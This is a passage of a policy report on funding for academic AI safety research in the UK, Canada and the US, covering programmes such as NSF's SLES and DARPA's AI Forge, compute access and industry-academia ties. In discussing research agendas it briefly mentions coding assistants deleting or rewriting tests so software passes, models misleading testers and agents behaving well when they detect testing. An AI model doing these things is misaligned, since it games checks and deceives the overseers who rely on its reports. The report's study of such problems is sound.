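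Sixty projects won grants of £50,000 to £1 million, averaging about £450,000. Winners can also get computing credits and advice from the institute's researchers. The winners come from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Five of the seven people on the grant program's advisory board are academics, and the other two come from Google DeepMind and Redwood Research, a nonprofit.

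The success rate was about 7.5%, almost the same as Cyber Trust's 8% in 2004. This indicates strong demand, but it doesn't measure how many of the rejected proposals were good. The 41 shortlisted applicants whom the institute turned down could serve as a comparison group. Nobody seems to have followed such a group for Cyber Trust.

The project seems good at attracting people from other subjects. Besides the economists, it is paying Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford to test a training method whose results should be easier to predict. It is less clear whether such people will stay, since the medical researchers in Kyle Myers's study quickly returned to their earlier subjects.

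The UK AI Security Institute has made it harder for academics to keep working on AI safety. In February 2026 it promised to open applications for a second round of grants that summer. *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Any professor who spent the spring preparing a proposal must wait for one of those. The payment terms are also awkward for small organizations. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after a report on milestones, so grant holders must first cover salaries themselves.

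The UK AI Security Institute has two smaller programs, both described in its *Grants*. The Challenge Fund gives AI security projects between £50,000 and £200,000 each. It has £5 million in total, according to the UK government, enough for 25 awards of the maximum size. An earlier program chose 20 projects on risks to systems such as hospitals and energy grids.

### ARIA changes course

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives its program directors wide discretion, much as DARPA does. Its Safeguarded AI program set out to produce AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 funded projects on the underlying theory, 16 of them led by universities. Many of the researchers are mathematicians or programming language specialists whom a machine learning program might have missed.

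ARIA had also planned to give £18 million to a nonprofit that would develop the machine learning. It cancelled the competition for the money in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, the program's director at the time, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had improved faster than expected, so ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the nonprofit was meant to develop. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on uses such as energy networks and moved toward cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. Existing projects on those uses can run to their planned end. An autumn 2026 call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for cyber defense work, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

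The reasoning was sensible, since an agency shouldn't spend £18 million on something that companies are about to produce anyway. But it shows a problem that was much smaller in the older fields. An AI safety program can lose its rationale within a year, whereas cars change slowly enough for a five-year research plan to remain relevant. Funders of AI safety therefore have good reason to change direction often, which gives students good reason to worry.

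### Small grants in Canada

The Canadian government pays for university research through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which had announced 24 projects by March 2026:

| Announced | Projects | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 Catalyst grants | CA$100,000 each for one year |
| November 2025 | 2 Solution Networks | CA$700,000 each over two years |
| February 2026 | 4 alignment projects | CA$165,000 each for one year, with a possible second |
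| March 2026 | 8 Catalyst projects in social science and the humanities | More than CA$1 million in total |

CIFAR's AI safety awards total a little over CA$4 million. The four alignment projects are also part of the British-led Alignment Project, so adding the two programs together would count some projects twice. These details come from *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025), *Computer science professors receive CIFAR grants for AI safety* (University of Waterloo, 2025), *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026), and *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026).

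A Catalyst grant from the first round can support up to two postdocs for a year, which mostly helps groups that already exist. The leaders of three of the four alignment projects already held national AI chairs. The fourth leader, Yonatan Kahn of the University of Toronto, plans to use simulated particle physics data to study how AI systems learn.

Canada's new AI strategy promises to expand the institute's ability to test models, according to the Prime Minister of Canada (2026). The strategy lists CA$50 million for the institute, but this apparently isn't new money. Counsel Public Affairs, a lobbying firm, traces it to the 2024 budget.

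### Plenty of fellows, few PhDs

Unlike early cybersecurity, AI safety has fellowships outside universities that train junior people by pairing them with experienced researchers, usually for a few months. The best known, MATS, began as a project of Stanford students. Organizers of technical fellowships expected between 2,000 and 2,500 people to finish in 2026, more than three times the number of technical researchers on the 2025 list. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so the field has no shortage of interested people.

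MATS reports that 80% of its earlier alumni went on to work in AI safety, though it is a prestigious program and other programs may have lower rates. Many of those jobs aren't in universities. For example, the founder of Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for deception, paused a PhD in machine learning to work on AI safety and joined MATS before starting the organization. That was probably good for AI safety, but universities lost a potential professor.

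PhDs are much scarcer. The 16 active university groups on the list average about eight people. If five of the eight are PhD students who take five and a half years to finish, the groups together produce about 15 PhDs a year. NSF's figure for American cybersecurity in the early 2000s was seven a year. Professors outside these groups train students too, so the real number is higher, but it must still be far below the number of fellows.

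Organizations that hire from the fellowships say they need more senior researchers who can guide others. George Strawn described the same shortage in cybersecurity in 2002.

Falling enrollment could make it harder to hire those professors. Undergraduate enrollment in American computer and information science programs dropped by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, and graduate programs have lost 27% of their students in two years. PhD programs may still get plenty of good applicants, but a department with empty seats in its undergraduate classes has less reason to add a post in a new subject.

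### What the field still lacks

Academic AI safety already has researchers who identify with it and far more papers than it had five years ago. It has some shared research problems, and the UK institute publishes lists of questions it wants answered. It also has courses, though student clubs may have brought in more people. In a 2023 Coefficient Giving survey of 329 people who worked on major global risks or were likely to, a quarter named a university group among the four biggest influences on their careers. The survey left out people who had heard the same arguments and chosen another career, so it can't show how often such groups succeed.

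AI safety is weaker on conferences. Its researchers publish mostly at general machine learning conferences, whereas security researchers had all four of their main conferences before NSF started its program. This may not matter much while the general conferences welcome safety papers, but it means that reviewers from the wider field decide much of what counts as good safety work.

The most serious gaps are in permanent posts and steady funding. Two of the 18 university groups ever on the list closed in 2024, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which helped start the field in 2005. Most of the others are built around one professor and could disappear if that person left. NSF ran a cyber-physical systems competition year after year, but no British or Canadian program has yet done the same for alignment. A student who began a PhD in autumn 2026 on an Alignment Project grant will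 need support until about 2032, and no one yet knows which program will pay for the later years.

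## What have NSF and DARPA done for AI safety research so far?

NSF has run one grant program devoted to AI safety, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), which offered $20 million in two rounds, in 2023 and 2024, and has not had a third. In 2026 NSF joined DARPA in starting AI Forge, which gives universities a year to complete a project. Neither program supports a new PhD student through graduation.

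### A program that donors helped to pay for

NSF spent about a year negotiating SLES with its partners, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors. NSF published the call for proposals on February 27, 2023, so the talks began well before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. That may be why the program wasn't specifically about chatbots. It covered any "learning-enabled system", meaning a system that contains machine learning, and NSF's examples came from medicine, criminal justice, finance and cyber-physical systems (CPS).

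Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program. If NSF supplied the other $15 million, it added three dollars for every dollar donated. That is a good deal for a donor, unless NSF would have funded similar research anyway. The person who announced the call for proposals on an alignment forum thought the donors' support had been essential.

The program's $20 million was a lot for AI safety, given that one estimate put worldwide spending on the subject in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million, but it was small for NSF. Each round offered about a quarter as much as the first CPS competition, after adjusting for inflation. At the costs assumed earlier for CPS, $20 million would pay for about 22 PhDs.

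Donors paid a quarter of the program's cost, but under the terms in NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF ran the reviews and made every decision. The donors could watch the process and read the proposals, the reviews with reviewers' names removed, and the grant holders' progress reports. Their employees could not take part in a proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

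NSF offered "Foundation" awards of up to $800,000 over three years and "Synergy" awards of up to $1.5 million over four. Proposals were due on May 26, 2023, and January 16, 2024, and NSF expected to make about nine awards each time. Nonprofit research organizations and American universities and colleges could apply. A researcher could join only one proposal per deadline, but a university could submit any number.

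### What counted as evidence of safety

Machine learning researchers usually measure a system's performance on a fixed set of test examples. NSF considered this weak evidence of safety, because a system can do well on the examples and then fail in conditions that they don't include. It also acknowledged that checking every possible input may be impossible. It therefore asked applicants for something in between, and returned without review any proposal that lacked one of these sections:

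- **Components:** the parts of the system that learn, and why they suit the task.
- **Rationale:** what "safe" means for the whole system, in plain language, and why it matters.
- **Safety Plan:** the conditions under which the system should be safe, and a way to measure how far it is.
- **Validation:** a plan to check that measurement through simulations, prototypes and work with real systems.

Synergy projects had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. Applicants could rely on mathematical proof, experiments or both.

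University of Pennsylvania's *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* describes one funded project, which aims to train a robot to cook pasta and set a table. The team planned to use a logical language to specify what the robot must do and what it must avoid, such as spilling water. Because the robot can't recognize spilled water from the words alone, the researchers would supply visual examples to connect the words to its camera images. The robot would monitor its own work, and the team would set up a mock kitchen in ways likely to make the robot fail.

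Such a plan is harder to write for a coding assistant. A researcher could measure how often the assistant deletes tests to make software pass, but an assistant that never deletes tests could still cheat by rewriting them. NSF's rules allowed research on narrow properties like this one, and its list of dangers included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which fairly describes an alignment failure. But the rules were easier to meet for researchers who already knew how to specify the safety property they were studying, such as a safe distance between two cars.

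NSF also excluded projects that applied existing machine learning without addressing safety, or that made a system safer only by making it more accurate. It ruled out work on protecting systems against attackers too, although AI Forge later made this one of its three subjects.

### Mostly robots and vehicles

On October 31, 2023, NSF (2023) announced that it was investing $10.9 million in the program's first projects. There were 11 of them, two more than it had planned, with an average of about $990,000 each. NSF published a short summary of every project, and they can be sorted by subject:

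| Subject | Projects | What the researchers study |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles, power systems and other autonomous systems | 7 | The kitchen robot; a supervisor that steps in when a robot is about to do something unsafe; rare events in power systems; stress tests for self-driving cars; three projects on keeping autonomous systems safe in unfamiliar conditions |
| Generative AI, including language models | 2 | Checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT; ways to verify and enforce limits on what a model generates |
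| General machine learning | 2 | Recognizing data unlike the training data; safety guarantees for systems that learn by trial and error |

A few of these choices are debatable. For example, NSF's summary of a project at the University of Nebraska and Augusta University mentions only "autonomous systems", but Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* gives avoiding collisions with cars, bicycles and pedestrians as an example. Learning by trial and error is common in robotics, so a stricter count might put eight projects in the first row. Projects on autonomous machines far outnumber those on language models on any reasonable count.

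NSF doesn't seem to have published a similar list for the second round. CPS-VO, the online hub for CPS researchers, lists two of that round's awards, which both run from October 2024 to September 2027. Tianyi Zhang of Purdue University is studying how to find and repair faults in self-driving vehicles' software. Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech is combining control theory with methods for proving that software behaves correctly, according to CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*. These two projects may not be typical of the round, because a CPS directory is likely to list projects of this kind.

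It is also unclear how many people applied. Michael Littman, an NSF official, was pleased with some "fantastic" proposals, according to Potomac Officers Club, an organization for government contractors. But without the number of proposals, there is no success rate to compare with the 11% of the first CPS competition, and no way to tell whether NSF received few good proposals on language models or rejected many.

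### How relevant was the research to alignment?

A call this broad could easily fund work with little bearing on alignment. The announcement of the call on an alignment forum said that NSF's calls are usually broad, and that this one included subjects alignment researchers cared about, such as understanding how a model works and detecting unusual behavior. It also said that NSF had excluded research likely to make AI much more capable.

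One commenter thought this went too far, because NSF had excluded only projects that made systems safer solely by improving their ordinary performance. A researcher could still propose a tool for understanding models that turned out to be more useful for building powerful AI than for making it safe. The commenter was right about the wording, but a stricter rule would be hard to enforce, since understanding a model better can nearly always help someone improve it.

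The awards give some support to people who worried about relevance, since only two of the first 11 projects were about the kind of AI that most alignment researchers study. But NSF had never promised an alignment program, and a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is also a safety failure. Researchers had three months to write their first proposals, half a year after ChatGPT came out, and the groups best prepared to test safety on a real system already had robots or vehicles. NSF's staff also had links to the CPS community. One of the program's four contacts, David Corman, had promoted CPS research while he worked for Boeing.

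Another defense is that methods can transfer between subjects. A hospital might use the same method to detect that a patient is unlike any in a model's training data, whether the model reads scans or answers questions in English. Proofs that a vehicle will stay in its lane are less likely to transfer to language models, because they rely on equations for how the vehicle moves, and a language model has no such equations.

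Some of the work may also have been existing research under a new label. The kitchen project looks like a real change, because older methods for checking software didn't have to connect the word "water" to a camera image. Vamvoudakis's project is closer to his previous specialties, which include reinforcement learning, control theory and safe autonomy. NSF probably didn't have to persuade him to change subjects, though that doesn't make it a bad project.

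### The Pennsylvania workshop

On February 26, 2025, Rajeev Alur, who led the kitchen robot project, organized a one-day meeting of SLES grant holders and other researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. Most of the grant holders came from control theory, CPS or formal methods (mathematical techniques for checking that a system meets its specification), according to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). So Alur also invited researchers in machine learning theory and language models.

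The SLES grant holders thus drew up their broader agenda after both competitions had closed, whereas the CPS workshops had come before the program.

Several of the roughly 80 people there had been involved in the older programs, including Růžena Bajcsy in Trusted Computing and Insup Lee in CPS. George Pappas had won grants in the first competitions of both CPS and SLES. Only two participants worked for companies (IBM and the research firm Galois), and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

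Participants divided into groups on defining safety, designing for it, analyzing it, and attacks and defenses. The group on definitions found that people used the word "safe" in at least three senses. A system might be safe because it never enters a dangerous state, because it withstands attackers, or because people can understand it and know what to expect. Safety also depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs care. The group wanted better languages for writing safety requirements and test problems that different research communities could share.

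The group on analysis explained why nobody has a complete method. A mathematical proof can cover the worst case, but the techniques don't work well on very large models and can't easily handle requirements about meaning. Statistical guarantees are easier to obtain but can miss rare events. A delivery robot that avoids collisions on 99.9% of its trips would still collide on about 1,000 trips in a million, and the percentage applies only if future trips resemble the tested ones. Monitoring a system during use can catch some of the remaining failures, but software that monitors a car's vision system often can't determine whether there is a pedestrian ahead.

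A major concern for designers of machine learning systems was that researchers often test artificial dangers. For instance, researchers might change an image in ways no person would notice, while a car is more likely to encounter rain, fog or an altered road sign.

The discussion of attacks dealt most directly with language models. Participants wanted more research on AI agents that use other software, poisoned training data for robots, groups of agents that might mislead one another, and models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, which had come out a month earlier. These subjects were much closer to current AI than those of most SLES projects. But the workshop's report has little about AI systems that deceive their developers or pursue their own goals, which are central concerns in alignment.

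The workshop also produced an argument that the government should spend more on academic safety research, because companies have trouble profiting from safety and therefore give it a lower priority. PITAC made much the same argument about computer security in 2005. The researchers making the case would benefit from the funding, but their reasoning doesn't depend on that. The argument is most convincing for harms to people other than a company's customers, because companies already have good reason to prevent failures that would drive customers away.

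### After the last deadline

NSF has since archived the program, as NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* shows. NSF did not cancel it early. It had announced only two deadlines, and HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a federal grant listing, gives an archive date of February 15, 2024, a month after the second deadline.

The grants continued, but NSF seems to have held no new competition specifically for AI safety that professors could enter when their grants ran out. They can still apply to the CPS program or SaTC 2.0, but NSF doesn't reserve any of either program's money for AI safety.

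Work on the kitchen robot began in October 2023. Any three-year project that started then would have ended in autumn 2026, before students recruited for it could finish a PhD. The two known awards from the second round end in September 2027.

### From the AI Action Plan to AI Forge

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 devotes one sentence to what became AI Forge. That sentence, quoted in DARPA's *AI Forge*, called for "a technology development program led by DARPA" to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems and adversarial robustness. DARPA was to work with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing center at NIST. The White House therefore chose the lead agency and the subjects before researchers met to discuss an agenda.

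At the workshop in January 2026, eight frontier AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and other government representatives agreed on a list of research challenges. Universities don't appear in DARPA's description of the participants, although they are supposed to do the research.

The resulting report came out in June. It contains 15 challenges, five in each area:

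| Area | Aim | Examples of the challenges |
|---|---|---|
| AI interpretability | Helping people understand why AI systems behave as they do | Finding the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of steps; explaining the actions of AI agents |
| AI control | Making systems reliably carry out what people intend | Getting a model to recognize when it should ask for help; predicting from tests how an agent will behave in use |
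| Adversarial robustness | Keeping systems reliable when someone attacks them | Coping with poisoned training data; defending against attackers that learn from each attempt |

DARPA justifies the program by arguing that the armed forces need AI that can act quickly when lives are at stake, and that companies see no immediate profit in some of the necessary research. The claim about profit is more plausible for some challenges than others. Every company that sells AI agents wants to stop attackers from hijacking them, but far fewer customers need an agent that can handle files at several levels of secrecy without mixing them up.

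Much of the agenda is recognizably AI safety research. DARPA discusses systems that learn a goal different from the one their operators intended, and agents that behave well because they have worked out that someone is testing them. Both problems come from alignment research, and SLES funded little work on them in its first round.

Other parts of the program are about using AI sooner and more widely. One interpretability challenge is to evaluate AI systems that do scientific research, partly to help them make discoveries faster. Another challenge concerns systems that keep learning while in use, and DARPA assumes that their military benefits outweigh the risks. The program is meant to make such systems secure enough for the military to deploy, though a researcher could reasonably conclude that they are too dangerous. DARPA also hopes the research will speed the adoption of AI by companies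 and federal agencies.

NSF's role in AI Forge also differs from its role in SLES. Three divisions of its computing directorate ran SLES. Erwin Gianchandani, who spoke for NSF when it announced AI Forge, heads a different directorate, which works to turn research into technology. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, lists 13 government sponsors. Most are from defense, and only NSF and CAISI are outside the military and intelligence services.

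### How a university competes

DARPA's request for information drew nearly 130 responses from universities before it closed on June 22. DARPA considers this proof of urgent national demand, but responding committed a university to very little, and provosts have good reason to express interest in a new source of money.

The program attracted universities of many kinds. In August the forum had 129 members, among them MIT, Berkeley, West Point and Dakota State University. The members included 12 of the 15 institutions with first-round SLES projects. Stanford and Princeton were not members.

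Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the competition, which GovSignals describes in these steps:

1. Riverside sends the call for proposals to universities in the forum.
2. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge.
3. AI Forge's Governing Council reads the abstracts and invites some teams to a pitch day.
4. The teams present their ideas, in person or online, and the council chooses the winners.
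5. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
6. The researchers have 12 months to do the work and then demonstrate the results to the council.

DARPA originally told universities to expect AI Forge projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year, but it capped first-round budgets at $1.5 million, including overhead. SLES Synergy projects had the same maximum but could last four years, so an AI Forge team can spend about four times as much per year. The money can pay for students, but like other one-year grants, it favors existing groups. A group with a budget that large also has to replace a lot of money when the year ends.

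The limit of one abstract per university spreads opportunities around the country. It also means that part of the competition happens within each university, where a provost may have to choose between an established professor and an assistant professor with a more unusual idea. NSF set no such limit for SLES, and the University of Pennsylvania led two of the first 11 projects.

The project's leader and any co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents, and the leader must spend at least 20% of their time on the project. Other foreign researchers, such as professors on temporary work visas, can do technical work but can't lead. Every participant who isn't a citizen, including permanent residents, must submit extra forms and get DARPA's approval before joining the pitch phase. NSF's call for SLES proposals had no citizenship rule. DARPA's conditions could discourage some of the young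 professors whom a new field most needs, though such conditions were likely in a program with military sponsors.

AI Forge is more generous in other ways. DARPA promises researchers access to the most capable models and large amounts of computing power, on top of the $1.5 million. In the first round, this access is through the cloud. That should be enough to study how a model behaves, but some interpretability research also requires seeing the model's internal calculations, which the companies would have to allow.

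All projects must also count as fundamental research, and DARPA expects teams to release what they produce under licenses that let anyone reuse it. This openness is an important difference from the early 2000s, when DARPA turned to classified security research.

### The first winners

The first deadline was August 24, 2026, according to Granted AI's *AI Forge*, a listing for grant applicants. GovSignals' *AI Forge* confirms the round has closed and says the organizers will publish the next schedule on the program's portal. The program had no active projects in August, and DARPA's page still listed no winning teams in October.

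DARPA expects to issue a new call about every six months, so universities that lost or didn't apply can enter a later one. It also plans to update the 15 challenges on the same schedule. Regular calls could partly make up for the short projects, but a professor who plans a second project around this year's challenge may find that DARPA has replaced it.

The program's eventual size is also unclear because DARPA's public descriptions don't include a total budget. Thirteen projects at the first-round maximum would cost $19.5 million, nearly as much as NSF offered in both rounds of SLES.

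The first CPS solicitation offers a useful comparison, since NSF wrote it with the explicit aim of creating a research community.

| | First CPS solicitation (2008) | SLES (2023) | AI Forge, first round (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the agenda | Academics and program officers, through several years of workshops | NSF, after negotiations with donors | The White House, then companies and defense and intelligence agencies |
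| Length of projects | Up to 3 years, or 5 for large projects | Up to 3 or 4 years | 12 months |
| Maximum budget | $200,000 to $1 million a year | $800,000 or $1.5 million in total | $1.5 million in total |
| Main limits on applicants | Two proposals per person | One proposal per person at each deadline | One abstract per university; leaders must be citizens or permanent residents |
| Access to AI models | Not needed for most projects | Researchers made their own arrangements | Cloud access to frontier models |
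| Openness of results | A shared hub for results, software and teaching material | A data-sharing plan and a public summary of each project | Fundamental research, with open-source licenses expected |
| Meetings for grant holders | Every year | Every year | A final demonstration to the council |

AI Forge does better than the other two on access to equipment and probably on the release of software. It is weakest on time, which matters most for training new researchers. DARPA says it wants a "durable research ecosystem", and its forum could help by keeping universities, companies and agencies in contact between projects.

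### A workshop on securing AI

A National Academies meeting in Washington on April 20 and 21, 2026, could lead to another program. The agenda, *Securing AI Systems* (2026), covers attacks on AI agents, ways to measure security, and which lessons from older computer security still apply. One session was about how AI security differs from both cybersecurity and AI safety, which suggests that AI security researchers haven't yet agreed on their field's boundaries.

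Ellen Zegura of NSF helped open the meeting, and Howie Shrobe of DARPA and Dan Massey of NSF led discussions. Kathleen Fisher, who started DARPA's HACMS program and now works at the British agency ARIA, spoke about the connections between AI, cybersecurity and formal methods. Companies were much better represented than at the Pennsylvania workshop, with speakers from Microsoft, Google and Meta.

In the last session, participants discussed research priorities and where to invest. Workshops on CPS had ended with similar discussions before NSF created a program, but agencies also send people to many meetings that don't lead to one. NSF issued its first CPS solicitation about two years after the Austin workshop. At that pace, a call for proposals on securing AI would appear in 2028.

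## What do university researchers and AI companies each need from the other?

The researchers who took control of a Chevrolet in 2010 could study it without General Motors' permission because they had bought the car. Anyone can pay to use a frontier AI model too, but the customer gets only its answers. The company keeps the records of how it trained the model and the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds.

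University researchers need access that only AI companies can give, and often more computing power than a university can afford. Companies need universities to train their future employees. They also benefit when outsiders check their work, because customers and regulators have good reason to doubt a company's own report that its model is safe.

### What researchers can study with each kind of access

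| What the company provides | What it lets researchers do | A study it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests and read the answers | Count how often a coding assistant deletes tests to make software pass |
| Extra permissions | Turn off safety filters, see how likely each word of an answer was, or train the model further on their own examples | Find out whether a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack would be able to |
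| Downloadable weights | Observe and change the model's internal calculations | Look for a pattern that appears when the model lies, and see what happens if they suppress it |
| Training data and checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Trace a behavior to its origin | Find out when a model began to mislead its testers, and what it was learning from at the time |

These levels roughly follow the categories in Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A small extra permission can make a big difference. Suppose a model that handles payments would approve a particular fraudulent payment once in 10,000 tries. A researcher who submits that payment 1,000 times through the public interface has about a 90% chance of never seeing the mistake. If the company reveals the probability of each possible answer, the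 researcher can find the problem with a single request. This works less well for an AI agent that takes hundreds of steps, because it can go wrong in too many ways to check.

Companies have legitimate reasons for caution. A competitor could use the same probabilities to work out the model's size and design, and a criminal could misuse a version without safety training. Supervising outsiders also takes employees' time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks, for example by letting researchers run their tools on the company's servers without copying the weights. They also suggest non-disclosure agreements, but these can cause problems for professors and students, who need to publish.

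Short access periods also limit university researchers. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 working days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. An organization with its tests ready can learn something in a week, but a PhD student who has to invent a test would barely have started. Students also need a model to stay available, because nobody can repeat their experiments if the company withdraws it halfway through a PhD.

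*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that companies decide how much access outsiders get and often let them only send requests. It lists four organizations that have had deeper access: two government bodies, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, and two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research. Professors may therefore have to compete with other outsiders for a company's limited time.

Downloadable models avoid much of this difficulty. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek have published the weights of some of their models, so researchers can keep a copy for as long as a project lasts. But many of these companies withhold the training data, as Chesterman and Loy (2026) point out in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Results from a downloadable model may also not apply to the most capable models, whose weights companies usually don't publish.

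### How much computing power do universities have?

Companies have far more money for AI research than universities do. In 2021 the US government provided $1.5 billion for academic AI research outside defense, and Google spent about as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone, according to Chesterman and Loy. By 2024, companies were producing 90% of notable AI models.

The government's main response is the National AI Research Resource, a program that gives researchers computing power and other tools. In September 2026, NSF announced that the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will jointly operate a center to run the program (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). The center is meant to help NSF give more researchers access to the resource (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's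 AI research infrastructure*).

A month earlier, NSF had started a separate $100 million program of regional computing hubs. The program will support ten hubs at first and encourage them to connect with the national centers, according to Bennet (2026), *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*. NSF describes the hubs as partnerships that include state and local governments, which could add to the federal money.

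If the first ten hubs divided the $100 million equally, each would get $10 million. A hub that spent half of that on AI chips, at $40,000 each including a share of the server, could buy 125. That would be enough to study many downloadable models or train them further, but companies use tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model. AI safety researchers would also have to share the chips, since NSF intends the hubs to support scientific research of all kinds.

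More computing power helps researchers study only the models they can download or build themselves. A professor with 1,000 chips still can't examine the internal calculations of a model whose weights are secret, so public spending on computers can't replace agreements with companies.

### Who writes the safety papers?

Leading universities publish more AI safety papers than the biggest AI companies, but researchers cite the companies' papers much more. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They counted generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and defined safety broadly to include reliability and bias.

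| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 795 | 383 |
| All generative AI papers | 6,104 | 2,157 |
| All generative AI papers, with credit divided among authors' institutions | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Average citations per paper, with credit divided | 22 | 78 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Safety also made up 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% of the universities' papers.

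Citations are a better measure of influence than of quality. The first paper about a famous model often comes from the company that built it, and most people who later study the model cite that paper. The comparison also includes only six universities, so the academic share of all safety papers must be larger. But it omitted the main version of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had 13,000 citations and would have increased the companies' lead.

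Strauss and colleagues argue that companies neglect problems that appear after people start using their products. The universities produced 53 papers mentioning misinformation and related subjects, compared with eight from the companies. They also produced 53 on medical settings, compared with nine. These gaps are much wider than the overall difference in output. But the team found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, and only 38% of the misinformation papers and 26% of the medical ones were about safety. The counts therefore show where academics do more research, but they are weaker evidence about safety research.

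### Writing papers together

Strauss and colleagues also found surprisingly few papers with authors from both groups. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, studied a much larger set of about 127,000 preprints from 2021 to 2025 across all areas of AI. They couldn't identify employers for more than a third of the 2025 papers, so they checked a sample from each year by hand. Their estimates imply that roughly a quarter of papers each year had authors from both universities and companies.

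They then asked how many papers would be joint if researchers chose their co-authors at random. For example, if four in five researchers worked at universities and teams of five formed at random, about two-thirds of papers would be joint. The real share was well below the random one in each of the main areas they examined. But most people write papers with colleagues they see every day, so few fields would match the random share. It is more telling that the joint share barely changed while the total number of papers more than tripled.

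Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, studied papers from two major AI conferences between 2010 and 2023. Academics led most of the papers written jointly with companies, and the content of these papers didn't differ significantly from that of other papers. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that companies dictate the topics, but published papers don't show which questions a company declined to pursue or which results it kept private. Other studies, cited in *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), found that AI research involving companies concentrates on a limited number of tasks and methods.

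### Where do the people go?

About 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to industry, according to research that *Towards Industrial Convergence* cites. AI may not be unusual in this respect, since NSF reports that more than 65% of new PhDs in engineering, physical sciences and computing who have a definite job are going to industry.

Strauss and colleagues observe that academics constantly join company laboratories and return, but they give no figures. A professor who comes back after two years at a company may know which problems matter and whom to ask for access. One who stays at the company can no longer take on PhD students, which is a serious loss in a field where many university groups depend on a single professor.

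The movement of researchers from universities to AI companies isn't necessarily harmful to AI safety. Someone who learns to detect deception in a small model at a university may be able to apply the method to a frontier model only by joining the company that owns it. But if almost every graduate joins a company, universities will struggle to train the next group.

### The case for letting companies lead

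Companies have the models, the computers and a large share of the experienced researchers. Their employees can test a model before its release, examine its internals and change how the company trains the next one. A professor who finds a flaw can publish a paper, but people at the company may not read it. Many safety researchers presumably stay at frontier companies because they think they can achieve more there.

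In an open letter of October 8, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, acknowledged that people inside these companies have "vastly more information and resources" with which to make a difference. But he urged them to leave, arguing that company safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to release.

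Some employees had reached similar conclusions. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team a few weeks earlier, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt them too much. The argument does not assume bad intentions. A company that delays a model for three months of extra tests when its rivals don't may lose customers without making the world much safer.

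These departures help universities less than one might expect. Benton was joining METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Bengio invited people to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. That would be over ten times what NSF offered in both rounds of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) combined. Bengio is recruiting for his own organization, though he had publicly warned about AI's dangers well before founding it.

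Leaving also has a drawback, because if the most worried employees go, less worried ones will make more of the decisions. Whether that matters depends on how much influence the worried employees had, which outsiders have little way of knowing.

### The case for universities

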